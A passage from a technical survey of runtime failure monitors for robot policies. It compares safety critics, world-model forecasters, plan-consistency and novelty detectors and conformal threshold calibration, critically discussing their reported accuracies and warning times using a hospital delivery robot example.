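Ahmed and Begum also report an AUROC of 99.3% for Q. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of failures a monitor catches against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failing case a more alarming score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 50%, and at 100% some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. A case can be a single state or a whole run. In the paper, 99.3% is the figure for single states, but on the project page it is the figure for whole runs, and the figure for states is 96.2%.

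The project page and the paper's appendix give the average warning time as 23 ms before failure. The main text gives 8.2 steps, or 410 ms, and does not reconcile the two figures. One control step lasts 50 ms, so a 23 ms warning is shorter than one step. Even 410 ms would be too short for the delivery robot's brakes to engage.

AUROC doesn't measure how early a score warns of failure, so a score that rises only just before each failure still ranks the cases perfectly. In a separate comparison on 480 episodes, h alone reached 99.9%, the same as Q, although h doesn't look ahead. Q's advantage appeared only in deceptive states, where h was positive but the run later failed. There, the average scores of safe and unsafe states differed by 0.93 standard deviations under Q and by 0.29 under h.

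By its equation, Q should turn negative at the first step of any run that is bound to fail, because multiplying a negative number by γ shrinks it without changing its sign. The short warnings therefore suggest that the learned Q is a poor approximation of the Q the equation defines, or that these runs became bound to fail only late.

### Forecasting in a latent space

A critic assesses safety directly from a state and an action, whereas a monitor with a world model first predicts what the action will lead to and then uses a classifier to assess that prediction. Predicting the next camera image pixel by pixel would be slow, and most of the computation would go to details irrelevant to safety, such as the pattern on the floor tiles. Most of these monitors therefore work with a latent state, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers into which a neural network has compressed the image.

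For the delivery robot, a monitor of this kind would work in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the current camera image into a latent state z.
2. A dynamics model takes z and the policy's next ten commands and predicts the latent state after those commands.
3. A classifier compares the predicted state with what it has learned from past runs and outputs a risk score.

Only the third step needs labels. The dynamics model can learn from any recording, because each recorded step shows what the previous command led to.

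Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) built an early monitor of this kind in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*. To avoid having to collect failures, they used human interventions as labels. A person supervised the robot and took over when something seemed about to go wrong, and the classifier learned to recognise the states just before each takeover. It had three classes (normal operation, about to fail, and human in control) because interventions and failures often happen in similar states, and separating them made the classifier more accurate.

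At each step the monitor simulated 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, by alternating between the policy and the dynamics model in the latent space. It first checked whether the predicted states were far from anything in the demonstrations. If they weren't, the classifier estimated the risk of failure. The monitor called for human help over a predicted failure only if it had flagged at least five of the last ten states. This rule reduces false alarms, but it delays the call until at least four steps after the first flag, and the forecast covers only ten.

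Liu, Dass and colleagues compared their system with ThriftyDAgger, which uses a safety critic and the disagreement between several copies of the policy to determine when to request help. In tests on real robots, after three rounds of deployment and retraining, the robot and its human helper together packed coffee pods successfully in 92.5% of attempts with the new monitor and 57.5% with ThriftyDAgger. For assembling gears, the success rates were 82.9% and 70.0%. The comparison slightly favours the new monitor because a person watched the robot throughout its first round, although the researchers kept the number of interventions consistent across methods.

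### Foresight

In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to much longer tasks. They started from V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model whose encoder had learned from internet video, and trained its dynamics model on robot recordings. Foresight takes eight camera frames and the policy's next block of actions and predicts a latent state. A second network then turns the history of these predictions into a failure score. The history matters because an object on the table is normal before a grasp but suggests failure after one. A version that judged each step separately did little better than chance on real robots, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.59.

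The researchers compared Foresight with earlier monitors on three sets of simulated tasks. The earlier monitors used the policy's internal activations, measured how unusual a run looked, or used a different video model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one.

| Tasks | Average length | Runs | AUROC, Foresight | AUROC, best baseline | Balanced accuracy, Foresight | Balanced accuracy, best baseline |
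|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 steps | 500 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 steps | 319 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 steps | 400 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Foresight's lead is clearest on the BEHAVIOR-1K tasks, household chores such as setting mousetraps or cooking hot dogs. The balanced accuracies are probably a little too high, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold setting that gave each method its best result. On real robots, Foresight had the highest AUROC with three of four policies, between 0.87 and 0.93, and came second with the fourth, at 0.79.

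They report no lead times. Their AUROC uses the highest score a run reaches at any point, so a peak long after the decisive mistake counts as much as one before it. In their example runs, the alarm comes before the episode ends, but it may still come after the mistake, because a robot that has dropped a book can keep moving for some time before the episode counts as a failure. Each Foresight check also takes 183 ms on a data-centre graphics processor, during which the delivery robot would travel 37 cm.

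### ReAP

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) measured timing as well as accuracy. ReAP has a detector and a predictor, and either can raise the alarm. The detector scores the current image. The predictor estimates the latent state that the proposed actions will lead to, and the detector's final layer scores this state as it would a real one. The detector learns its latent space from successful and failed runs, so the space emphasises the differences that matter for failure, whereas Foresight's encoder learned from general video.

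The simulated experiments covered four combinations of policy and task set, with 192 or 300 training runs each and separate runs for setting thresholds and testing. The main measure, balanced time-weighted accuracy, gives more credit for a detected failure when the alarm comes earlier in the run. ReAP scored highest on this measure in all four combinations, ahead of up to eight baselines. It ranked first on ordinary balanced accuracy in only one combination, so its advantage is mainly in timing.

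ReAP's performance varied considerably with the policy it monitored. At one threshold setting, with the OpenVLA policy, it raised an alarm in 62 of 75 failed runs and 21 of 75 successful ones. With the π0 policy, it raised an alarm in 51 of 60 failed runs and 3 of 90 successful ones.

On average, ReAP's first alarm came about 40% of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as 100%. Measuring the lead time also requires knowing when the run went wrong, so Liu, Qing and colleagues had a vision-language model look through the images and mark roughly when each failure began. Among the failures that ReAP detected, the alarm came before this point by an average of 8.1% of the run's length with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π0, or about 43 and 24 frames in a failed run of 535 frames. Some of the more accurate baselines raised their alarms only after the failure had begun.

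The predictor, however, forecast only one step ahead for OpenVLA and ten steps ahead for π0. Most of the lead must have come from signs of trouble that were already visible, or from alarms that happened to be early. With π0, a longer forecast didn't make the predictor's first alarm earlier. It came 46.4% of the way through with a one-step forecast and 47.9% with a 30-step forecast.

The predictor's performance still depends on the proposed actions. Its time-weighted score fell from 0.683 to 0.618 when the researchers gave it actions from a different run of the same task, and to 0.520 when they retrained it without any actions. In some runs, the predictor raised an alarm about the next action before anything had visibly gone wrong.

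They also ran ReAP on a real two-armed robot and let the policy continue after each alarm. Across 40 test runs per task, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates. The detector takes about 10 ms per image, and the predictor adds about 14 ms to the policy's own computing time.

### Where the failures come from

All these monitors need examples of things going wrong, or at least of people stepping in. If a robot collides once in 10,000 deliveries, collecting 50 collisions takes half a million deliveries. Examples of task failure were much easier to collect. ReAP's training set for picking cubes contained only 40 runs, but the policy failed about half the time.

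Human interventions avoid the damage, but they record when a person became worried, so a monitor trained on a nervous supervisor's interventions will warn too readily. They also don't show what would have happened without the takeover.

A reconstructed scene can supply as many failures as needed, as long as it reproduces them correctly. TAIL-Safe's reconstruction copies the look of the workspace but not friction or contact forces. It had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot. A reconstructed corridor for the delivery robot would also need people who behave realistically when a robot drives at them.

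Foresight and ReAP reduce labelling work by using only one label per run, success or failure, but these labels don't show which moments of a failed run were dangerous. Foresight labels every step of a failed run "failure", with extra weighting to encourage early detection. ReAP uses a target that rises steadily from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at its end. When Liu, Qing and colleagues instead trained ReAP's detector with the same failure label at every step, its average first alarm came 95% of the way through the run rather than 45%. The rising target is still a guess, since a robot that drops a cup in the first second doesn't become gradually more likely to fail.

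A monitor's interventions can also mislead a critic trained on the robot's logs. Suppose the robot approaches a cart too fast, the monitor raises the alarm, and the robot brakes in time. The log contains no collision, so unless the intervention is marked, the critic will learn that approaching carts at this speed is safe. The logs have to record who or what was in control, as the three classes of Liu, Dass and colleagues do.

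### Errors that grow with the forecast

When a dynamics model predicts one step at a time, each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors accumulate. Suppose each step adds 1 cm of error and enlarges the existing error by 10%. After ten steps the forecast is off by 16 cm, and after fifty by almost 12 m. In a simulated future, the policy adds to the error because it chooses each action from a latent state that is already wrong.

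ReAP avoids most of this by predicting in one step how a short block of actions will end, then starting again from a real image at the next check. It can only predict a short way ahead, because the policy has proposed a limited number of actions and its later actions are unknown. Simulating 200 futures, as the 2023 monitor did, shows how much the outcomes might vary, but none of them will include a rolling cart if the dynamics model has never learned that carts roll.

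Errors can also spread through a critic's estimates, even though it doesn't simulate the future. Training with the Bellman equation moves each value towards the critic's own estimate for the next state, so an error near the end of a run can affect values all the way back to the beginning. Ahmed and Begum avoided this by computing their training targets from complete recordings. They assigned the last step +1 if the task succeeded and −1 if it failed, then worked backwards.

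### Using the monitor with a different policy

A critic's value depends on the policy because the Bellman equation contains π(s′), the action the policy would take next. A state 2.5 m from a cart may be harmless for a policy that brakes early and dangerous for one that doesn't. If engineers update the delivery robot's policy, the old critic still predicts the behaviour of the previous version.

World-model monitors have the same weakness to the extent that their classifiers learned from one policy's failures. Zhang and colleagues tested this on real robots with two policies, π0.5 and ACT. Foresight achieved an AUROC of 0.94 on ACT after training on π0.5, but only 0.56 on π0.5 after training on ACT, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They suggest this is because π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes. If it misses the toy lion it should pick up first, it may take a banana and come back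 for the lion. ACT tends to fail after the same miss, so a monitor trained only on ACT may mistake the start of a recovery for a failure.

ReAP's balanced accuracy fell less in a similar test. It dropped from 0.87 to 0.82 when a monitor trained on OpenVLA was tested on π0, and from 0.77 to 0.68 when one trained on π0 was tested on OpenVLA. New tasks were harder. On three tasks missing from its training data, ReAP had a balanced accuracy of 0.68, against 0.66 for the best baseline, even though the researchers had set the thresholds using successful runs of those tasks.

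## Warning signs in the policy's own behaviour

Safety critics and world-model monitors learn from failed runs, which are scarce when a robot rarely fails. A monitor can instead look for signs of trouble in the observations the policy receives, the features its network computes from them, or the actions it proposes. If the delivery robot keeps switching between plans to pass the cart on the left and on the right, something is probably wrong, and a monitor can detect the switching without any recordings of collisions. Most of these monitors need only successful runs. They score how far a new run departs from the successful ones and raise an alarm when the score gets too high. Here too, nearly all the experiments measure task failures.

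### Comparing successive plans

Many recent policies output an action chunk, a plan for the next h steps. The robot executes the first k steps, then plans again. Suppose the delivery robot plans 16 steps ahead, at ten steps per second, and replans after eight. The second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one then cover the same 0.8 seconds, so a monitor can compare them.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel around this comparison. They designed it for diffusion policies, which produce a plan by starting from random noise and refining it. Given the same image twice, a diffusion policy may plan to pass the cart on the left one time and on the right the next, and both plans may be fine. A monitor that compared two single plans would raise alarms over chance differences. Sentinel's consistency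 detector, STAC, compares whole batches of plans:

1. Each time the robot replans, STAC samples a batch of plans from the policy, for instance 256.
2. It keeps only the steps that the new plans share with the previous batch.
3. It computes a statistical distance between the two batches.
4. It adds this distance to a running total and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

One such distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. If a and a′ are plans from the old batch, b and b′ are plans from the new one, and k measures how similar two plans are, its square is

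MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

For the delivery robot, let k be 1 if two plans pass the cart on the same side and 0 if they don't. If half the plans in each batch go left and half go right, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, although two plans picked at random, one from each batch, would disagree half the time. If all the old plans go left and all the new ones go right, MMD² is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

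Agia, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs, using 50 runs for each simulated task and ten for a task on a real robot.

### When the plans agree on a mistake

A policy's plans can be consistent but wrong. If the policy doesn't detect the cart, successive plans all lead straight through it, and because they match, STAC's total hardly rises. A frozen robot's plans also match. In simulated tests where the policy mostly failed in these ways, STAC detected only 44% of the failures.

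Sentinel therefore runs a second check alongside STAC. A vision-language model receives a video of the run so far, the task description, the time elapsed and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is failing. The time limit helps it distinguish a slow robot from a stuck one. The video is also necessary, because GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, flagged every successful run when it received only a single image. Either detector can raise the alarm. Together they caught 93% of the failures that STAC alone had mostly missed, and Sentinel's false-alarm rate rose by 7%.

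Agia and colleagues also tested the parts separately on a simulated task, in which two mobile robots close a box, and on a real robot pushing a chair:

| Task | Monitor | Failures caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (erratic failures) | STAC | 99% | 6% |
| | Vision-language model | 77% | 9% |
| | Both (Sentinel) | 100% | 13% |
| Pushing a chair | STAC | 80% | 10% |
| | Vision-language model | 90% | 0% |
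| | Both (Sentinel) | 100% | 10% |

The chair results come from ten successful and ten failed runs, so 10% of either group is one run. On the box task, adding the vision-language model helped catch almost no additional failures and doubled the false alarms.

GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues consider this acceptable because a lack of progress rarely needs an immediate response, and they leave the urgent cases to STAC. The delay is acceptable when a robot has confidently put an object in the wrong place. But a delivery robot that confidently drives at a cart would escape both checks, because STAC would not flag its consistent plans and the robot would cover 28 m in the 14 seconds GPT-4o takes to answer.

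### Measuring unfamiliarity

Because distribution shift makes mistakes more likely, a monitor can also check for unfamiliar observations. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) compares nine warning scores in a framework called FAIL-Detect. The paper's own score, logpZO, uses a network trained on successful demonstrations to turn each observation into a list of numbers, z, that looks like standard random noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce numbers that are too large, so the score is the sum of their squares, ‖z‖².

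The researchers set thresholds from the policy's successful runs, using roughly 100 to 1,000 for each simulated task and about 30 or fewer on real robots. They tested the scores on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg, and on two real ones, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. The best scores reached an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These averages appear to take whichever score did best in each setting, so a single score chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse. LogpZO was the most consistent of the nine scores.

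STAC did poorly in this comparison. It needed 1.45 seconds of computation per step, against 0.04 for logpZO, and its alarm usually came after a successful run would already have finished. The fixed threshold on a running total caused part of the delay. When Xu and colleagues let the threshold change during the run, STAC's average detection time on the nut task, where successful runs took about 151 steps, fell from 352 steps to 119.

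### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

A monitor that measures only novelty can stop a robot unnecessarily or miss a coming collision. If somebody ties a balloon to a door in the hospital corridor, the monitor would stop a delivery robot whose training included no balloons, even though the robot might have driven past without trouble. Missing a collision is more dangerous. The robot may approach a cart exactly like those in its demonstrations and turn slightly too late, while the novelty score stays low until the collision.

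False alarms like those in the balloon example were common in the experiments. Xu and colleagues gave the real robots a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, or a green towel, though the training data had only white and grey ones. With thresholds set from runs in the usual conditions, most scores flagged most of the runs, and in some cases nearly all the successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. They got better results by setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed conditions, but a hospital can't do this for a change nobody has foreseen.

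Agia and colleagues found the same problem when they changed the size of the box that the robots had to close. Three monitors that measured how far the images differed from familiar ones raised a false alarm in every successful run, while STAC did so in 7%. With familiar boxes, one of these monitors, which used the policy's own image encoder, detected only a quarter of the failures. The other two, which used general-purpose encoders, detected all of them, but there were few because the policy succeeded in 91% of these runs.

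Policies also fail in familiar conditions. The policy that placed nuts on pegs failed in about 10% of runs with no change to the scene, sometimes because the nut slipped out of the gripper.

Monitors that learn from successful runs can also miss unsafe behaviour. A delivery in which the robot clipped a cart can still count as a success, and the monitor will then treat clipping carts as normal.

### Requiring two signs at once

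A monitor can ignore harmless novelty by waiting for evidence that the policy is performing poorly in response to it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when both the observations are unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain.

FIPER uses random network distillation to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. A target network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers on successful runs. The two outputs nearly match on familiar observations but diverge on new ones, because the predictor hasn't learned the target's outputs there. Both networks take the policy's own encoding of the image as input, so they should react mainly to differences that affect the policy.

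FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling a batch of plans and computing their entropy, or how widely they scatter over the possible actions. Variance would be misleading here. Suppose half the delivery robot's plans pass 1 m to the left of the cart's centre and half pass 1 m to the right. The variance is 1 m², but the entropy is only 1 bit because the plans fall into two narrow groups. If the plans are instead spread evenly between those two positions, the variance drops to a third of that, but the entropy, measured over eight equal bins, rises to 3 bits. The evenly spread plans are more alarming because many of them hit the cart.

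STAC handles this case less well. In the example above, when an undecided policy settles on passing the cart on the left, MMD² is 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, so an ordinary decision adds to the total. Römer and colleagues found that STAC typically reacts at such moments. *Making two action heads agree* (2026) reports a similar problem with a monitor that compares two outputs from the same policy. Even with thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the monitor fired more often at steps where several actions were valid.

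FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps, so that one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm. It needs no failures, only 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, including folding a rope into a pretzel. These are the averages for three versions, with detection time as a share of the maximum episode length:

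| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Sensitive | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both signs | Stricter | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Either sign | Sensitive | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

Römer and colleagues present the sensitive version with both signs as FIPER's main result. Its balanced accuracy was 0.78, against 0.69 for the best earlier monitor, and ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing a chair. However, it raised an alarm in about a third of successful runs, and the conformal guarantee on false alarms covers only the stricter threshold. The researchers also chose each method's window and threshold type using its results on these same five tasks, so all the scores are probably a little high.

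FIPER requires both signs, so it can miss a failure that shows only one. A policy that drives confidently at a cart produces low entropy, no matter how strange the cart looks. FIPER still caught most failures, but Römer and colleagues had caused many of them by changing block sizes, target positions or the rope's starting shape. These changes make observations unfamiliar, which favours a monitor that detects unfamiliarity.

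### A classifier on the policy's internal features

A VLA may constantly meet new tasks and objects, so a monitor that treats everything new as a failure would make it almost unusable. *SAFE* (2025) argues this and returns to learning from failures, in the hope that failures on different tasks look alike inside the network. When the VLA π0-FAST failed at simulated household tasks, its internal features moved into the same region regardless of the task. The researchers call this region a "failure zone".

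SAFE takes the features from the VLA's last layer, before the VLA converts them into an action, and passes them to a small network with one or two layers. This network learns from successful and failed runs of many tasks, with one label per run. SAFE adds less than a millisecond of computing time, whereas sampling ten plans instead of one from π0-FAST more than doubles the time the policy needs.

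The researchers tested SAFE on tasks missing from its training data. In simulation, they used three VLAs on one set of tasks and a version of π0 on another. The better of SAFE's two designs had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the new tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative, which compared features with those of stored runs. STAC did slightly better than SAFE with π0-FAST, at 0.85, but it had to sample ten plans per step.

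The real-robot results were much weaker. The researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and held out three tasks at a time. On the held-out tasks, no method's AUROC exceeded 0.64. The features of successful and failed runs also overlapped in plots. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied and the failures had less in common. If so, a hospital would still have to collect failures for each new job it gives the robot, which SAFE was meant to avoid.

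Like Foresight, SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) identifies this as a source of noise and tries to pick out the critical steps instead. Its monitor, which also reads a VLA's internal features, outperformed a vision-language model that was given the video of each run.

### Different policies fail differently

The best warning sign may depend on how a policy generates its actions. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, compared three architectures using only the commands they sent to the robot. VQ-BeT assembles its movements from a learned vocabulary, a bit like words. Diffusion Policy refines noise into a smooth plan, and ACT predicts a chunk of actions directly. Gupta ran 450 episodes in simulation and computed how well each sign separated failures from successes on 250 of them. The first two policies had to push a T-shaped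 block into place, and ACT had to pass a cube from one robot arm to another. The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance:

| Sign in the commands | VQ-BeT (100 episodes) | Diffusion Policy (100 episodes) | ACT (50 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the motion reverses | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Smoothness from one step to the next | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
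| Commands over the speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Standing still | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Jerk was a good warning sign for VQ-BeT but useless for Diffusion Policy. Switching between items in VQ-BeT's vocabulary makes the motion jump, while Diffusion Policy tends to fail smoothly, sometimes by stalling. Gupta concludes that no single monitor works for all architectures, so engineers should match the monitor to the policy.

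The table only partly supports this conclusion, because the reversal rate predicted failure on all three, and Gupta recommends it as the main sign for each. The results also can't show that architecture made the difference for ACT, because ACT was tested on a different task and on a robot with 14 joints. The 95% intervals are also wide. For ACT's reversal rate, the interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99.

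Gupta tested whether speeding predicts an unfinished task. Speed limits did poorly, which Gupta calls a strong negative result about the most common safety check in VLA software. But engineers limit a robot's speed mainly so that it hits people less hard, and a speed limit can do that even if fast episodes succeed more often, as they did by a small margin with Diffusion Policy.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that no single monitoring method detects every failure, because consistency checks use only the policy's outputs, progress checks require an understanding of the task, and forecasts depend on a learned model of the dynamics.

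### Which signs come before the failure

An unfamiliar observation can come before the mistake it leads to, and an uncertain plan concerns actions the robot hasn't carried out yet, so both can give some warning. Suppose the delivery robot plans 1.6 seconds ahead, and its plans become uncertain as soon as they reach the cart. The robot needs at least one second's warning to avoid the cart, so an immediate alarm would come in time. If the monitor waits 0.8 seconds for another uncertain plan, only 0.8 seconds remain and the robot hits the cart.

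Other signs appear only once the behaviour has gone wrong. A progress check can detect a stall only after the robot has stalled, and the reversal rate rises only after the robot has started moving back and forth. Gupta computed every sign over whole episodes, so a policy that got stuck early and moved back and forth until the time limit would count as a correctly predicted failure. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

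FAIL-Detect's alarms often coincided with the failure itself, for example when the nut slipped from the gripper or two arms dropped a hammer between them. SAFE marks by hand when each failed run went wrong and reports that the alarm can come before that point, but in its real-robot examples the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped. FIPER's average detection time of 0.30 is early in the episode, but the paper doesn't record when the failures began, so the lead time is unknown.

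Published detection times are also hard to compare because papers treat missed failures differently. FIPER leaves them out of its average, as does the definition in *Progress Probes P^2* (2026), which follows Sentinel's formulation of the problem. *SAFE* counts a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. Leaving out missed failures can make a monitor look faster if it misses the ones that take longest to spot.

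A monitor can appear to detect failures when it is only measuring time. In one of the simulators used in SAFE, a successful run ends when the robot finishes the task, while a failed run continues to the time limit, so counting steps would separate the two perfectly. SAFE prevents this by evaluating all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one. STAC's running total also depends on run length, because it keeps growing until the run ends. Römer and colleagues found that such totals worked much better on tasks where failed runs were far longer than successful ones, and concluded that the totals detected failures mainly by run length.

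## Setting the alarm threshold and controlling false alarms

When violations are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one delivery in 1,000 would end in a collision, and a monitor catches 95% of these with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 deliveries, it raises an alarm in 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 1.9% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

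False alarms also accumulate with repeated checks. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over 220 steps, or 22 seconds at ten steps per second, is 1 − 0.999²²⁰, about 20%. Over a five-minute delivery it is 95%. Real steps aren't independent. An odd-looking doorway, for example, stays in view for a while, so false alarms cluster and the true figure is probably lower. It can't be calculated from the per-step rate alone, so a useful guarantee has to cover whole episodes.

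Lowering the threshold on a monitor's risk score catches more violations but causes more false alarms. Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, use the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps as the score. They learn this probability from a limited number of runs, so they give each transition in their model a range of probabilities and use the highest risk that any model within those ranges produces. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the monitor never estimates a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the same observations would. This caution favours false alarms over misses, but it doesn't limit either.

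### Calibrating on held-out runs

Many scores, such as the distance between two batches of plans, aren't probabilities at all. Conformal prediction can set a threshold for any of them. Engineers record n runs in which nothing went wrong and which they did not use to train the monitor. They note the highest score in each run and sort these peaks from lowest to highest. To limit the false-alarm rate to α, they set the threshold at the pth peak, where

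p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If a new run comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks above the pth old peak, and the chance of that is (n + 1 − p)/(n + 1), which is at most α.

With 50 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 49th smallest peak, and the chance of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9%. Without the "+ 1" in the formula, the threshold would be the 48th smallest peak, and the chance would be 5.9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector, omits the "+ 1" and therefore describes its error level as approximate.

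The correction matters more with fewer runs. For ten runs and α = 5%, p is 11, but there is no 11th peak, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 runs. Sentinel and FIPER used ten runs for their real-robot tasks, which can guarantee a false-alarm rate of 9.1% at best.

The method needs independent samples, but the scores within a run depend on each other, so engineers take only one number from each run. Agia calibrates STAC on full runs for this reason, and the resulting limit on false alarms applies to the whole of a new successful run. FIPER's more sensitive threshold treats time steps separately, which Römer and colleagues acknowledge leads to more false alarms.

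When a monitor combines two detectors, the limit on its false-alarm rate depends on how it combines them. FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores indicate failure, so its false-alarm rate can't exceed that of either score alone. Sentinel raises an alarm when either detector does, and under that rule two detectors with false-alarm rates of 5% each could together reach 10%.

A single threshold can also be too high for parts of a run. If the score normally rises whenever the robot passes through a doorway, a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms there will miss smaller signs of trouble in an open corridor. *FailureSpot* (2026) and *Robot-WATCHDOG* therefore vary the threshold over the run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* sets it to the average score curve of normal runs plus a margin calibrated on each run's largest deviation from that curve.

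### What a 5% guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineers might have collected, but they collect only one set, and it may be unlucky. With 50 runs and the threshold at the 49th peak, the monitor's actual false-alarm rate has a 28% chance of being above 5% and a 3% chance of being above 10%. More calibration runs reduce this spread.

The guaranteed false alarm rate is also an average over different kinds of episodes. If 90% of deliveries go through quiet corridors and 10% through crowded ones, a monitor could meet a 5% guarantee while raising a false alarm in 2% of the quiet deliveries and 32% of the crowded ones. Staff on a crowded ward could reasonably find 32% too high.

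Calibration on normal runs controls only false alarms. A monitor that assigned random scores would meet the same 5% limit while missing nearly every collision. To limit misses, engineers have to calibrate on runs that ended in violations and set the threshold near the low end of those runs' scores. Limiting misses to 5% takes at least 19 violations, so a hospital with one collision per 1,000 deliveries would need about 19,000 deliveries to collect them.

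### Forecasting whether a specification will hold

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) also uses conformal prediction to calibrate a forecast, here for specifications in signal temporal logic. A run's margin ρ is positive if the run satisfies the specification, and for □ (d ≥ c) it is the smallest value of d − c during the run. A neural network predicts the rest of the run from the monitor's observations so far, and the monitor computes the margin ρ̂ of this predicted run.

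The calibration measures how optimistic the predictions are. For each held-out run i, the error is

R⁽ⁱ⁾ = ρ̂⁽ⁱ⁾ − ρ⁽ⁱ⁾

and C is the pth smallest error, with the same p as before. For a new run,

P(ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C) ≥ 1 − α.

A monitor can therefore clear the run if ρ̂ is greater than C and raise an alarm otherwise. Suppose C is 0.3 m for the delivery robot. If the predicted margin is 0.5 m, the calibrated lower limit on the real margin is 0.2 m. If the predicted margin is 0.2 m, the monitor raises an alarm, although the robot might well have passed safely.

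This calibration controls misses. The chance that the monitor clears a run that then breaks the specification is at most α. The calibration doesn't limit false alarms, because a poor predictor makes C large and the monitor may then raise an alarm in almost every run.

The limit on misses is weaker than it looks, because it caps misses as a share of all runs. If the monitor clears only 10% of runs, half of those could break the specification and the monitor would still meet a 5% limit. If one delivery in 1,000 would end in a collision, a monitor that cleared every delivery would also meet that limit. To guarantee that the monitor misses at most a tenth of these collisions, α would have to be 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 calibration runs.

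Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in two simulators with α = 5%. In one, an F-16 flew a ground-avoidance manoeuvre. At 2.3 seconds into the run, the monitor had to predict whether the aircraft would stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. In the other, two controllers steered a car through a long left turn. The car had two requirements: first, to stay within a set distance of the lane centre, and second, to recover promptly from a smaller deviation. Each row of the table covers 100 test runs.

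| System | Requirement | Calibration runs | Runs with an error of at most C | Runs cleared that broke the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | Stay above 750 m | 5,680 | 96 | 0 |
| Car, imitation learning | Stay near the lane centre | 200 | 95 | 1 |
| Car, barrier function | Stay near the lane centre | 200 | 95 | 0 |
| Car, imitation learning | Recover promptly | 200 | 98 | 1 |
| Car, barrier function | Recover promptly | 200 | 92 | 2 |

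The results fit the guarantee, even the score of 92, since a monitor with a true rate of 95% would score 92 or lower in about one in eight tests of this size. The same network worked for both of a controller's requirements because it predicts the car's motion and the monitor then applies the specification. Lindemann and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate.

The guarantee covers a single prediction, made at a time the engineers choose in advance. A monitor that made a new prediction at every step would have more chances to be wrong, so it would have to divide α among its predictions to keep the same overall limit on error.

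Lindemann and colleagues' second method shows the drawback of dividing α this way. It sets a separate error limit for each predicted state, then looks for the worst run that stays within all the limits. For the F-16's 200 predicted states, each limit gets an α of only 0.025%, so it equals the largest error in all 5,680 calibration runs. This makes the method more conservative, and the car's 200 calibration runs were too few to use it at all. But it can identify which part of the specification is at risk, which could help the robot choose a new plan.

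### Testing a barrier function by betting

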